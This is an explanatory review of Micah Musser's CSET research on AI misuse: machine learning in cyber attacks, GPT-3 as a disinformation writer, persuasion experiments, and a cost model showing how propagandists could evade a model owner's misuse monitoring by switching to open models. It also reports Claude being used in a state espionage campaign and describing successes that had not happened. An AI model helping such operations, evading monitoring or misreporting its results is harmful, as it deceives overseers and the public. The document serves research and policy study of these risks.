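# Micah Musser on AI misuse risk: tests, costs and countermeasures

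## Who Micah Musser is and what the work on AI misuse covers

Micah Musser was a research analyst from 2020 to 2023 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. In those years Musser wrote, sometimes alone but more often with colleagues, about misuse risk, meaning the chance and scale of harm from people who deliberately use AI for harmful ends. Most of this writing deals with cyber attacks and covert propaganda, in particular the fear that governments and hired firms would use programs that write fluent text to fill social media with propaganda.

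Musser's post was in CSET's CyberAI Project, according to CSET's profile page, *Micah Musser*. Musser came to it from a research assistant job at another Georgetown centre and left for law school at New York University, according to Lawfare's contributor note, *Micah Musser*. The NYU Law Review (2024) listed Musser as a staff editor for 2024–25. The latest known text on AI under Musser's name dates from 10 August 2023, when GPT-4 was the most powerful model OpenAI offered. The views below therefore date from the summer of 2023 or earlier, and no later statement has turned up to show whether newer models have changed them.

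### The writings and the question of credit

Eight texts bear on misuse, or on how to judge and govern powerful AI. In order of publication, with the question each team or author took up:

- November 2020: Ben Buchanan, John Bansemer, Dakota Cary, Jack Lucas and Musser, *Automating Cyber Attacks*. How might attackers apply machine learning, and which uses are likely or unlikely to attract them?
- May 2021: Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Musser and Katerina Sedova, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. How well can GPT-3, the text-writing system that OpenAI announced in 2020, produce disinformation?
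- June 2021: Musser and Ashton Garriott, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. Will machine learning give the defenders of computer networks a decisive advantage, or only help them keep pace?
- January 2023: Josh A. Goldstein, Girish Sastry, Musser, Renée DiResta, Matthew Gentzel and Sedova, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). How might text-writing AI change covert propaganda, and what could limit the damage?
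- April 2023: Musser, Lohn, James X. Dempsey, Jonathan Spring, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Brenda Leong, Cindy Martinez and others, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. The title's first three words name the study of attacks that make AI systems fail or leak information, and of defences against them. How far do these weaknesses differ from those of ordinary software, and what does the law have to do with them?
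- July 2023: Musser alone, *China Isn't Losing Sleep Over ChatGPT* (2023), in The Diplomat. Are China and the United States really racing each other in language models?
- August 2023: Musser alone, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), with a plain-language companion, CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*. Would these models save propagandists money, and could a model's owner cancel the saving by watching for misuse?
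- August 2023: Zachary Arnold and Musser, *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure* (2023). Why have existing laws done so little about AI?

Musser's other work from these years is less closely related to AI misuse. It includes a report with Lohn on how long the computing power behind record-setting AI systems could keep growing, a survey of AI researchers, and an opinion piece in The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (2023).

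Six of the eight texts are joint work, which makes it hard to identify Musser's own view. A reader cannot tell who drafted a given sentence, who argued against it, or who accepted it for the sake of agreement. Musser's name comes first on the reports of June 2021 and April 2023, but the order of names is only a hint.

The January 2023 report does not show that Musser supports the countermeasures it describes, because he was one of six authors and they declined to endorse any of them. For example, government controls on AI hardware appear in the report's table of options, but not as a recommendation from Musser or the team. The six came from CSET, the Stanford Internet Observatory and OpenAI, which sells access to the kind of model the report discusses. Goldstein and colleagues warn that this may bias them. They drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, but state that the report does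 not represent a consensus of those who attended.

The sole-authored texts are better evidence of Musser's own views. In the cost paper, Musser writes in the first person and takes responsibility for all errors, after thanking DiResta, Sastry, Goldstein and Lohn, all co-authors of earlier reports. The paper repeats some of the team's judgements. Goldstein and colleagues hold that no single measure will remove the threat of AI-written propaganda, and Musser holds that technical safeguards alone, in whatever combination, probably will not either. That view can fairly be called Musser's own, but credit for claims that appear only in a joint report belongs to the team.

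The Diplomat article is about rivalry between states rather than misuse, but its reasoning is close to that of the cost paper. US Senator Mike Rounds had responded to calls for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments by warning that America's rivals would leap ahead. Musser considers what China stood to gain from language models. Chinese researchers favoured computer vision and industrial uses. A chatbot that invents facts or makes politically awkward remarks is a danger to a government that polices speech. China's economy, which is built on manufacturing, gains less than America's from automating office work. Musser also notes that fewer new Chinese language models appeared in 2022 and that Beijing's reaction to American limits on chip exports was muted, and infers from all this that China lacked interest in language models.

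That last step does not strictly follow, because low output may also reflect a lack of means, and Musser briefly concedes that China had little hope of overtaking the United States. The evidence also stops in mid-2023, so the article is not a guide to Chinese AI today. But it is a good example of Musser's method, which is to examine the incentives of the actor people fear before judging how worried to be. The cost paper does the same with propagandists.

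### The basic terms

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition does not depend on whether the message is true or who spreads it, so it covers a government that pushes accurate news through fake local accounts but not a minister who lies at a press conference. The operators may want to persuade people, stir up those who already agree, or distract. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that paid staff to post under false identities, ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. In 2016 it organised both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Operations can also be domestic. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas linked to Brazilian lawmakers and to then President Jair Bolsonaro.

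A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to a prompt. GPT-3 set off much of the worry about misuse. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), against 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Because of its larger size, GPT-3 could often do a task after being shown a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained it for that task. This means someone can use a general-purpose model for propaganda without it being specially designed for that.

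How people access a model matters as much as what it can do. An API-accessible model stays on its owner's servers, and users' programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The owner can watch those requests and cut off anyone who seems to be producing harmful content, measures Musser calls monitoring controls. OpenAI at first made prospective users of GPT-3 describe what they wanted it for, then dropped its waiting list about eighteen months after announcing the model. Anyone can download an open model, which Musser's papers call "open source", and run it on their own machines, and Musser points out that nobody can then monitor what they do with it or penalise them for it. Musser sets aside finer grades of access, such as release to approved researchers only, reasoning that an outsider at a given moment has either no access, access through an API, or a download.

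A model can also change category against its developer's wishes. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone leaked it to the public.

Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further for a particular task. Goldstein and colleagues expected that a propagandist could fine-tune a smaller, weaker model for less than it would cost to build a large one, though they could not tell how much less. Whether a mediocre open model is good enough for propaganda therefore depends partly on fine-tuning.

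Few of these works consider fully automated campaigns. Musser's cost paper usually assumes a human-machine team, in which people prompt the model, read its output, discard the bad drafts, lightly edit some of the others and post the results. Musser thought this more realistic than full automation for most campaigns, because quality and consistency usually matter. The exception is an operation meant only to distract, where the quality of any single post hardly matters and unedited output might be good enough.

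### The dispute over cheap propaganda

Late in 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Communications of the ACM published an article warning that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". It argued that misinformation would be easy to supply. Meta had published both a text-writing model, Galactica, and a description of how it was made, so anyone with the skill could build a similar one, and ChatGPT could produce similar nonsense anyway.

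Goldstein and colleagues were more guarded and said they wanted to avoid "threat inflation", but they explained how a flood might come about. If text becomes cheaper, more actors can afford a campaign, and firms that sell propaganda gain an edge by automating. Expensive tactics, such as writing a different message for each reader, become affordable. Investigators, who often catch campaigns by finding the same wording under many accounts, also lose that clue, because a model can word each post differently. The team was highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less confident about how propagandists would use them.

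The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) took the other side after the LLaMA leak. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that models only slightly weaker had been available to anyone for years, yet they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They doubted that such use was going undetected, since plenty of harmless or lazy misuse had come to light: students' homework, error-filled investment advice on a news site, and a science-fiction magazine swamped with machine-written stories. Their explanation, which they shared with the philosopher Seth Lazar, was that lies already cost very little to produce. Propagandists face other obstacles, such as reaching the people who might believe them. Narayanan and Kapoor described the January 2023 report as a good overview of hypothetical uses, "emphasis on hypothetical", and noted that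 companies selling models have an interest in arguments for keeping those models closed.

The weakest part of their case is the argument from the lack of known examples. A teacher who knows a student can catch a machine-written essay, but a propagandist has stronger reasons to hide and usually more practice at it. When a colleague raised roughly this objection, they replied that software for detecting machine-written text works fairly well on large quantities, and that evading it might cost more than writing by hand, but they gave no figures. Examples also appeared soon afterward. Musser cites networks of Twitter accounts that were posting ChatGPT's stock refusal message in April 2023, probably because somebody had connected the accounts to the model and was not checking the output. This shows that people were trying, but not that they persuaded anyone or that the model saved them money.

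Their point about bottlenecks is harder to answer because it concerns everything that happens after the text is written. Research on whether influence operations change minds has produced mixed results. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study led by the sociologist Christopher Bail that compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes in late 2017. They also cite a Soviet campaign of the 1980s that spread the story that the US government had made HIV in a laboratory. In a 2005 study, 27% of African Americans believed the story, though such a survey cannot show how many of them believed it because of the campaign.

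The debate over cost began before ChatGPT. On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3 under rules that kept speakers anonymous. Tamkin and colleagues report that one participant played down the danger of disinformation because photography and Photoshop had caused similar alarm and people had learned to be wary. Human labour might also remain cheaper. Others thought automation was far cheaper than training and paying writers. Neither side had numbers, and the participants agreed that somebody should study the economics empirically. The last open research question in the meeting summary is how much money and skill malicious actors would need to misuse language models, compared with other ways of reaching the same goals.

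Musser quotes that discussion at the start of the cost paper, nearly three years later, and reports finding only one public attempt in the meantime to model the choice facing a propagandist, a lecture by Tim Hwang that was mainly about faked images and audio. Musser attributes this neglect to secrecy, since influence operations do not publish their financial records. Musser limits the paper to the cost of producing content and concedes that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels. The paper therefore bears on the disagreement at the 2020 meeting about whether a model is cheaper than a writer, but its figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the price of text was never the obstacle.

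These writings address three questions, although Musser nowhere sets them out as a method. The first is whether the technology can do what people fear. The early reports examine what machine learning could do for attackers and defenders of computer networks, and test GPT-3 as a writer of disinformation. The second is whether misuse would be worthwhile, since people may not use a tool that works if the old way is cheaper or less trouble. The cost paper tries to find out when that would be the case. The third is what would change the answer. In the CSET summary, Musser explains that running the cost model many times, with each input drawn at random from its plausible range, can show which inputs affect the result most and so where to intervene. If a propagandist's savings depend mostly on how often the model's owner catches misuse, better detection is worth paying for. If they depend mostly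 on how many of the model's drafts are fit to post, training the model to refuse malicious requests may do more good.

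## Testing what AI can do in cyber attacks and disinformation

Between November 2020 and June 2021, Musser and colleagues at CSET published three reports on what machine learning could do for hackers, network defenders and propagandists. Machine learning software works out its own rules from examples or by trial and error, whereas older automation follows rules that a programmer wrote. Two of the reports, both subtitled "Hype and Reality", relied on other people's research. For the third, on disinformation, Musser and his colleagues ran their own tests.

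### What machine learning offered attackers

*Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into the steps that security specialists call the kill chain. The attacker studies the target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, opens a channel for controlling it, spreads to other machines on the network, and steals or destroys something. Attackers had already automated much of this with ready-made tools, so the authors asked what machine learning would add at each step.

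They expected the earliest gains in delivery, which often depends on fooling someone. Spearphishing, or sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person, was still mostly manual. Even so, Russian military intelligence used more than 9,000 spearphishing links in its 2016 operation against the Democratic National Committee and Hillary Clinton's campaign chair. Programs that write text seemed likely to speed this up. In one experiment, a program wrote tweets for politically active Twitter users, and 20% of recipients clicked on the harmless link. The authors thought attackers would welcome a system even if it removed only 80% of the work of writing each email.

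Machine learning also looked useful for finding flaws in software. A fuzzer is a program that feeds other software many inputs until one makes it fail, and a fuzzer that learns from its successes can search more effectively. The authors also expected attackers to use machine learning to hide, for example by making their messages look like a network's ordinary traffic.

Attackers faced several obstacles to using machine learning. Learning systems need data, and the data an attacker most wants, such as a company's emails or its normal traffic, is inside a network the attacker has not yet entered. An attacker who has already got in may no longer need the system. Defenders can also make a learning system fail by feeding it misleading data. Few people knew both machine learning and hacking well.

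But the authors expected slow adoption mainly because most attackers were already doing well enough without machine learning. NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, did billions of dollars of damage with a common password-stealing tool and a known software flaw. A state that wanted more such destruction had little reason to build a more sophisticated program. The authors argued that attackers would switch only where machine learning was "simpler, cheaper, or more effective" than their existing methods. Musser later applied much the same test to propaganda.

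They made one large exception for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score and gradually learns what works. Researchers had used it to master Go and the video game StarCraft II years before many experts thought possible, and some had begun training such programs to move through simulated computer networks. The simulations were simple, and a realistic one might require inside knowledge of the target. But forecasters had often been too cautious, so the authors thought it unwise to rule out that attackers could have a usable system within a few years.

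### What it offered defenders

Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reviewed academic research on defensive uses of machine learning and compared each use with existing practice. They did not state search terms or rules for choosing studies, so their review is informed but not systematic. They also left out the cost of deploying the methods, which strongly affects whether anyone adopts them.

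Musser and Garriott distinguished two ways to judge machine learning's effect on security. A counterfactual standard compares today's security with what it would be without machine learning, while a historical standard measures whether security has improved over time. They reserved the word "transformative" for technologies that met the historical standard, either by reducing the number of threats that need a human response or by changing how defenders work. Machine learning has been central to spam filtering since the early 2000s, for example, and email would be close to unusable without it, but better filters have mostly just kept pace with the growing volume of spam.

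Defenders used machine learning most for detection, where Musser and Garriott expected the least dramatic change. They cite a 2018 review of several dozen experimental results, which found that newer deep-learning methods were not reliably better than decades-old ones at recognising known types of attack. Machine learning also introduced new weaknesses. Cylance's malware detector blocked some legitimate games, so the security firm added a second model to let games through. Outside researchers then found that attaching text from the game Rocket League to malicious files got them past the detector nearly 90% of the time. Musser and Garriott saw more promise in using deep learning to sort alerts by urgency, since analysts could not investigate them all.

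Machine learning looked more promising for preventing attacks. One fuzzer based on deep learning found three times as many crash-causing inputs as a modified version of a leading conventional one. Reinforcement learning could plan penetration tests, in which friendly hackers probe a network for weaknesses. But the studies typically used simulated networks of around ten machines, and the computation needed rose quickly with network size. Machine learning could also help to sort bug reports and predict which flaws attackers would exploit.

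Research had produced far fewer results on responding to attacks already under way. Some programs had learned when to isolate or reset an infected machine in a simplified network. Musser and Garriott knew of no significant research showing that a learning system could respond in a wide range of ways to different attacks, and they did not expect one to take over the work of human investigators in the short to medium term.

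They thought the larger change might come from making neglected tactics easier to use. A honeypot is a decoy system that lures attackers and wastes their time. Perhaps only a quarter of organisations used honeypots or similar tools, while more than 90% used antivirus software, partly because keeping a decoy convincing takes so much work. If machine learning did that work, many more organisations could use decoys, and attackers would have to plan for them. Machine learning might also help to gather intelligence from criminal forums or group attacks by likely culprit, although they doubted that it could identify a culprit unaided.

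Overall they predicted gradual improvement, with no clear advantage to either side. Text generation favoured attackers and honeypots favoured defenders.

### From plausible attacks to real ones

Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry, who worked with Musser on the January 2023 report, later proposed a way to sort evidence like this. Their paper *The PPOu Framework* (2024) separates plausibility (can a system do a harmful task at all?), performance (how well does it do the task, and is it better than the alternatives?) and observed use (does anyone use it this way?).

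A single success is enough to establish plausibility, but a failure proves much less, because a better prompt or additional tools may bring out an ability that testers missed. Measuring performance requires a comparison with existing tools. Goldstein and Sastry cite an exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, but which did not check whether a search engine would have done as well. Observed use is the most direct evidence, but it comes from people who were caught, and they may differ from those who were not. It also may not match what people expected. In the 1980s, American officials worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

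Both "Hype and Reality" reports mainly assessed what was plausible and included some performance results from laboratories and simulations. Their forecasts about what attackers would do went beyond that evidence, as the authors acknowledged, and only later events could test them.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available security tools, and Claude's output sometimes described successes that had not happened.

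Parts of the 2020 analysis hold up well against this. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that even advanced AI attacks would depend on traditional tools, that powerful states had the most to gain, and that attackers would adopt the technology once it became easy to use.

Their account of the obstacles has proved less accurate. They assumed that an attacker would usually have to build a learning system, find experts to run it and collect data on the target to train it. A general-purpose language model removes most of that work, because its developer has already paid for the training and the attacker can give it instructions in plain English. They had foreseen that hacking tools based on machine learning might become easy to use, but they expected language models to write deceptive emails and reinforcement learning to plan attacks. A language model later did much of the planning too, although developers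 also use reinforcement learning to train such models.

The same goes for Musser and Garriott's doubts about scale. They thought that tasks such as moving through a network and choosing the next step would quickly require too much computation outside small simulations, though they allowed for a breakthrough and noted that attackers would want this technology as much as defenders. Their forecast that neither side would gain an overall advantage is harder to judge, because we can learn little from one campaign about how much AI was helping defenders over the same years. Claude's mistakes in 2025 don't establish a lasting limit either, because the models of 2026 are considerably stronger.

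### GPT-3 as a writer of disinformation

For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, Buchanan, Lohn, Musser and Sedova tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. OpenAI gave them free access to the system before it was open to the public. CSET summarises the results as follows.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human help |
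| Elaboration | A medium-length story with a chosen slant, from a prompt such as a headline | Did well, and consistently so after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new point of view | Did reasonably well with little oversight, in a small trial |
| Seeding | New material for a conspiracy theory such as QAnon | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Messages to divide people by race, religion or another trait | With human help, credible messages in minutes, some of them using stereotypes and racist language |
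| Persuasion | Messages to change readers' minds on a policy | With human help, changed some survey respondents' positions |

For most of these tasks, the evidence is the researchers' own judgement of the text, which is enough to show plausibility. The team also did one informal check, in which GPT-3 wrote a news story about the June 2020 protest at Lafayette Park in Washington and called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump". The team corrected such mistakes and passed the story round CSET, where most colleagues had trouble telling whether a person or a machine had written it, according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site. Buchanan said at the time that GPT-3 could not reliably produce coherent and persuasive articles much longer than a tweet, and the team did not test GPT-3's articles on volunteers.

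For the survey, the team had GPT-3 write short messages for and against positions on two issues, the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China, and people selected which messages to use. Members of the public read some of them, rated how convincing they were and gave their own views. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that the 1,171 American respondents found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when they already agreed with the position. Dunhill wrongly describes GPT-3 as open source, so these details deserve some caution.

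In the best-known result, the share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five messages against sanctions, according to CSET's summary. Breaking Defense instead reports that readers were 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the starting level, since a doubling from 5% to 10% would matter far less than one from 30% to 60%.

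Musser told the audience at a CSET event that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the survey's findings, including how long the effects would last. The survey put the messages in front of respondents, whereas a propagandist has to get people's attention first. It also did not test GPT-3 against real propaganda, so it could not show whether a propagandist would gain anything by switching to GPT-3. When asked whether anyone was already using such models for disinformation, Musser said it would not be surprising but that there was no good way to know.

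The authors nevertheless called their results a "low-end estimate" of what systems like GPT-3 could offer, reasoning that a government with more money, more technical skill and no ethical scruples would get more out of the technology than a few researchers could. That is a good argument about the quality and quantity of text, but a weaker one about persuasion, because a survey's artificial setting may make the effect look bigger than it would be on social media.

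Some press coverage was alarmed. Axios, in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), called the output of GPT-3 working with skilled operators "nothing less than frightening". The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research but objected to the headlines, arguing that people could make up lies more cheaply than GPT-3 could. But it overstated its own case by suggesting that GPT-3 was as likely to write gibberish as a sensible answer. The researchers were worried too, and Lohn said that the team had "grown pretty concerned". However, the team's written conclusion was that a flood of automated deception was plausible but not inevitable, and their evidence supports no more than that.

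### Later experiments on persuasion

In December 2021 Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, a team that did not include Musser, ran the comparison that the CSET survey lacked. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), they collected six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Russia or Iran. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style, and had it write three versions. They then surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and, as a control, gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything.

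One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

A little human help closed most of the gap between GPT-3's articles and the real propaganda. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles did not make the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, not significantly different from the figure for the real propaganda. Giving GPT-3 a better-written prompt raised agreement to 46.4%. Combining better prompts with the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic raised it to 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That last figure probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve,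 because the researchers used the survey results themselves to pick the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which were best or pay to test them first.

This is performance evidence, and much better than anything available in 2021. It supports the earlier team's view that people working with a model do better than the model alone. However, the benchmark was not demanding, because only 38.7% of readers found the real propaganda trustworthy. The experiment also measured opinions soon after people read a single article, often on a subject they may have known little about. The researchers suggested their estimates might be a lower bound, because newer models would write better and a real campaign could show people many articles. In a policy brief, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) went further and said the same experiment "likely underestimates" what language models can do.

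Researchers have since tested stronger models on a wider range of subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) distinguishes between thinking well of a message and being persuaded by it. The 63% in the CSET survey who found GPT-3's messages somewhat convincing are therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than the shift in views on China. Argyle et al. (2025) measured changes of mind in two experiments, using four AI strategies for arguing against people's existing views, some of which tailored the message to the reader or drew the reader into a conversation. All four changed attitudes compared with a control group and shifted support towards candidates who held the views in question.

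Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Training and prompting a model to be persuasive affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its ability to personalise the message did. The same methods also tended to make its claims less accurate. The most powerful model may not always be the most dangerous for propaganda, since someone can train a smaller model to persuade.

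Experiments outside surveys are rarer, partly because researchers cannot ethically run a propaganda campaign to see whether it works. Goldstein and Sastry describe one that avoided this problem, in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often than the human ones. This suggests that a bad actor could pass off machine-written letters as the views of real constituents, though a reply does not mean that the letter changed anyone's mind.

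*Generative propaganda* (2025) examines a real influence operation. DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign, began using AI tools partway through its life. Survey respondents read its articles on the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. With AI, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and its articles remained about as persuasive as before.

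## The cost model of AI-written propaganda

To find out whether a language model would save a propagandist money, Musser compared three ways to produce a large number of short social media posts. An operation can pay people to write the posts, have people work with a model accessed through an API, or have people work with an open model. Musser wrote a cost formula for each option and estimated the inputs from the little public information about propaganda operations.

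### The formulas and their inputs

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person can write in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster it is to prompt for and review a draft than to write a post | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Cost of running the model to get one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Usable-output rate | Varies by scenario |
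| λ | Chance, per draft, that the model's owner detects the misuse | Varies by scenario |
| P | Penalty, or what each detection costs the operation | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
| FC | Fixed cost of getting a model ready, including any fine-tuning | Varies by scenario |

For n posts, the three costs are:

- By hand: nw/L
- With an API-accessible model: (n/p)(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ)
- With an open model: (n/p)(w/(αL) + IC) + FC

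The term n/p is the number of drafts the operation needs. If three drafts in four are usable, it needs four drafts for every three posts, and someone has to review all four. Reviewing a draft costs w/(αL) in wages. On an API-accessible model, each draft also carries an expected penalty of Pλ, even if the operation rejects it, because the model's owner can still see it.

At the midpoints of the ranges, w is $5.47, L is 15, α is 6 and IC is about $0.01. A handwritten post then costs about 36 cents. Reviewing a draft costs about 6 cents, and running the model costs another cent. If p is 0.75 and there is no monitoring, each usable post costs about 9 cents. The operation saves 27 cents a post, or $2.7 million over ten million posts. That volume is realistic for some governments. Musser estimated, from files that Twitter released on campaigns between 2018 and 2021, that actors linked to Serbia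 and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets.

Because the model costs so little to run, whether AI-assisted posts are cheaper than human-written ones depends mostly on how many times faster people can review drafts than write posts (α) and on the share of drafts that are usable (p). Without the running cost (IC), an AI-assisted post is cheaper whenever α is greater than 1/p. For example, if people can review drafts six times as fast as they can write posts, AI-assisted posts are cheaper once more than one draft in six is usable.

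The wage range comes from three press reports on Russian operations, covering job advertisements from the Internet Research Agency in 2014 and 2015, the agency's 2014 budget, and a 2022 job interview at Cyber Front Z, which appears to be linked to the agency. Cyber Front Z wanted 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour, while the agency's Twitter staff had to write only five or six tweets an hour. Nobody had timed propagandists working with AI, so Musser took the range for α from studies of programmers using software that suggests code. The running costs come from the 2023 prices of OpenAI and Cohere, another company that sells access to language models, with an allowance for operators who run their own machines less efficiently.

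To handle the uncertainty, Musser calculated each result 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. The spread of results reflects the ranges Musser chose, so it is not a margin of error like an opinion poll's.

The model also samples wages and output independently, although the press reports suggest they are related. Cyber Front Z paid low wages and set high quotas, so its comments cost roughly 6 to 14 cents each, while the older job advertisements and tweet quotas imply 46 cents to $1.91 a tweet. At the midpoints of Cyber Front Z's wages and quotas, with the other inputs unchanged, AI would save only about $0.6 million over ten million posts. The saving therefore depends heavily on which kind of operation adopts AI.

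### The main results

On average across the samples, AI assistance becomes cheaper than writing posts by hand when p reaches 0.25, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.51. This threshold depends almost entirely on α. When p is 0.75, AI assistance saves an average of $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. This average is higher than the midpoint example's $2.7 million because slow writers make handwritten posts disproportionately expensive.

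Musser then estimated that a 4% chance of detection per draft, with an interval of 0.9% to 12%, would cancel that saving if the only alternative were to write by hand. In the midpoint example, each detection costs $6.84, the price of 75 minutes' work to get around a ban. A detection rate of 0.1% would lead to about 13,000 bans over ten million posts and cost the operation only about $91,000. At 1%, using the model would still cost about half as much as writing by hand, and at about 3% the saving would disappear. Musser's plain-language summary for CSET describes a rate of 10% as extremely hard to achieve in practice.

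These results depend on the assumption that a ban is only a nuisance. Musser said the range for P may be generous, since a banned operator may only need a new email address. But for some operations the range may be far too low, because a model's owner can also publish what it finds and expose fake identities that took months to build.

Musser also considered whether a government should train its own model. Suppose it can fine-tune an open model for $600 so that 85% of the drafts are usable, or spend $4.6 million, one estimate of the cost of training GPT-3, on a model whose drafts are all usable. The expensive model pays off only after about 410 million posts, with an interval of 82 million to 1.1 billion. The Chinese government fabricates an estimated 448 million comments a year, but Musser notes that scattered officials write many of them and that none of these officials would gain from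 paying for a model. Better open models might also appear before the government recovered its money.

### What an open alternative does to monitoring

Monitoring looks much weaker once the propagandist can switch to an open model. Let r stand for the cost of producing and reviewing one draft, w/(αL) + IC, and assume it is the same for both models. Let p₁ be the usable-output rate of the API-accessible model and p₂ the slightly lower rate of the open one. Leaving fixed costs aside, the propagandist stays with the API-accessible model as long as

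(r + Pλ)/p₁ < r/p₂, which is the same as Pλ < r(p₁ − p₂)/p₂.

Once the expected penalty passes that point, the propagandist switches, and stricter monitoring adds no further cost. Monitoring can therefore cost the operation at most nr(1/p₂ − 1/p₁) over n posts, which approaches zero as p₂ approaches p₁.

If p₁ is 0.75 and p₂ is 0.70, the midpoint values give a maximum added cost of about $67,000 over ten million posts. Without the open model, the maximum would be $2.7 million, forty times as much. A detection rate of about 0.07% would be enough to drive the propagandist away from the monitored model, but the operation would continue with the open model at almost the same cost.

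For these two values of p, Musser reports a much larger maximum, $740,000 on average, with an interval of $44,000 to $3.0 million. But the paper's equation gives an average of about $96,000 over Musser's input ranges. Even setting every input to its most expensive extreme gives only about $930,000, well below the interval's upper end. Another passage in the paper is consistent with the equation: it puts the maximum below $250,000 when both models have a p above 0.5 and the open one performs 90% as well as the other. Here the open model performs 93% as well (0.70 against 0.75), so the maximum should be lower still.

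The cause of the mismatch is unclear. The calculation may have multiplied by the penalty P once too often, which would give about $760,000, close to the reported $740,000, but this is a guess from the printed equations. The paper's code is in a single notebook in CSET's public repository, *disinfo-costs*, where the $740,000 figure can be checked before anyone uses it. If the equation is right and the figure is wrong, Musser's conclusion becomes stronger, because a nearly equal open model removes even more of the deterrent than the paper reports.

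### The distribution bottleneck

None of the three formulas includes the cost of getting people to see a post. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that writing was never the expensive part of propaganda. Later in 2023, in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they wrote that AI lowered bad actors' costs but gave them no new capabilities, and that the bottleneck had "always been distributing disinformation, not generating it". They repeated the argument in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024).

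*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies the objection to Musser's paper. It credits Musser with identifying the threat clearly and comparing the cost of evading monitoring on closed and open models. But it finds no analysis of whether existing defences work or whether the extra content would influence anyone. It also says that maintaining user profiles and avoiding moderation probably cost more than writing the content.

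Musser had largely granted this last point, and answered it by modelling an existing outlet that has already paid for its accounts. For such an outlet, the omission does not change which option is cheapest, because distribution costs the same for all three, but it does make the saving matter less. If distribution cost $2 a post, to take an illustrative figure, AI would still save 27 cents a post in the midpoint example. That would be 11% of the total cost instead of 74%, and a saving that small is much less likely to produce a flood of propaganda.

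The objection is weaker if AI also makes distribution cheaper. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a covert operation whose staff asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Political Disinformation and AI*, agrees that distribution is the hard part but expects cheaper propaganda to bring in countries that could not previously afford it. Musser's formulas cannot test that prediction because they assume an outlet that already has a network of accounts, which a newcomer would have to build.

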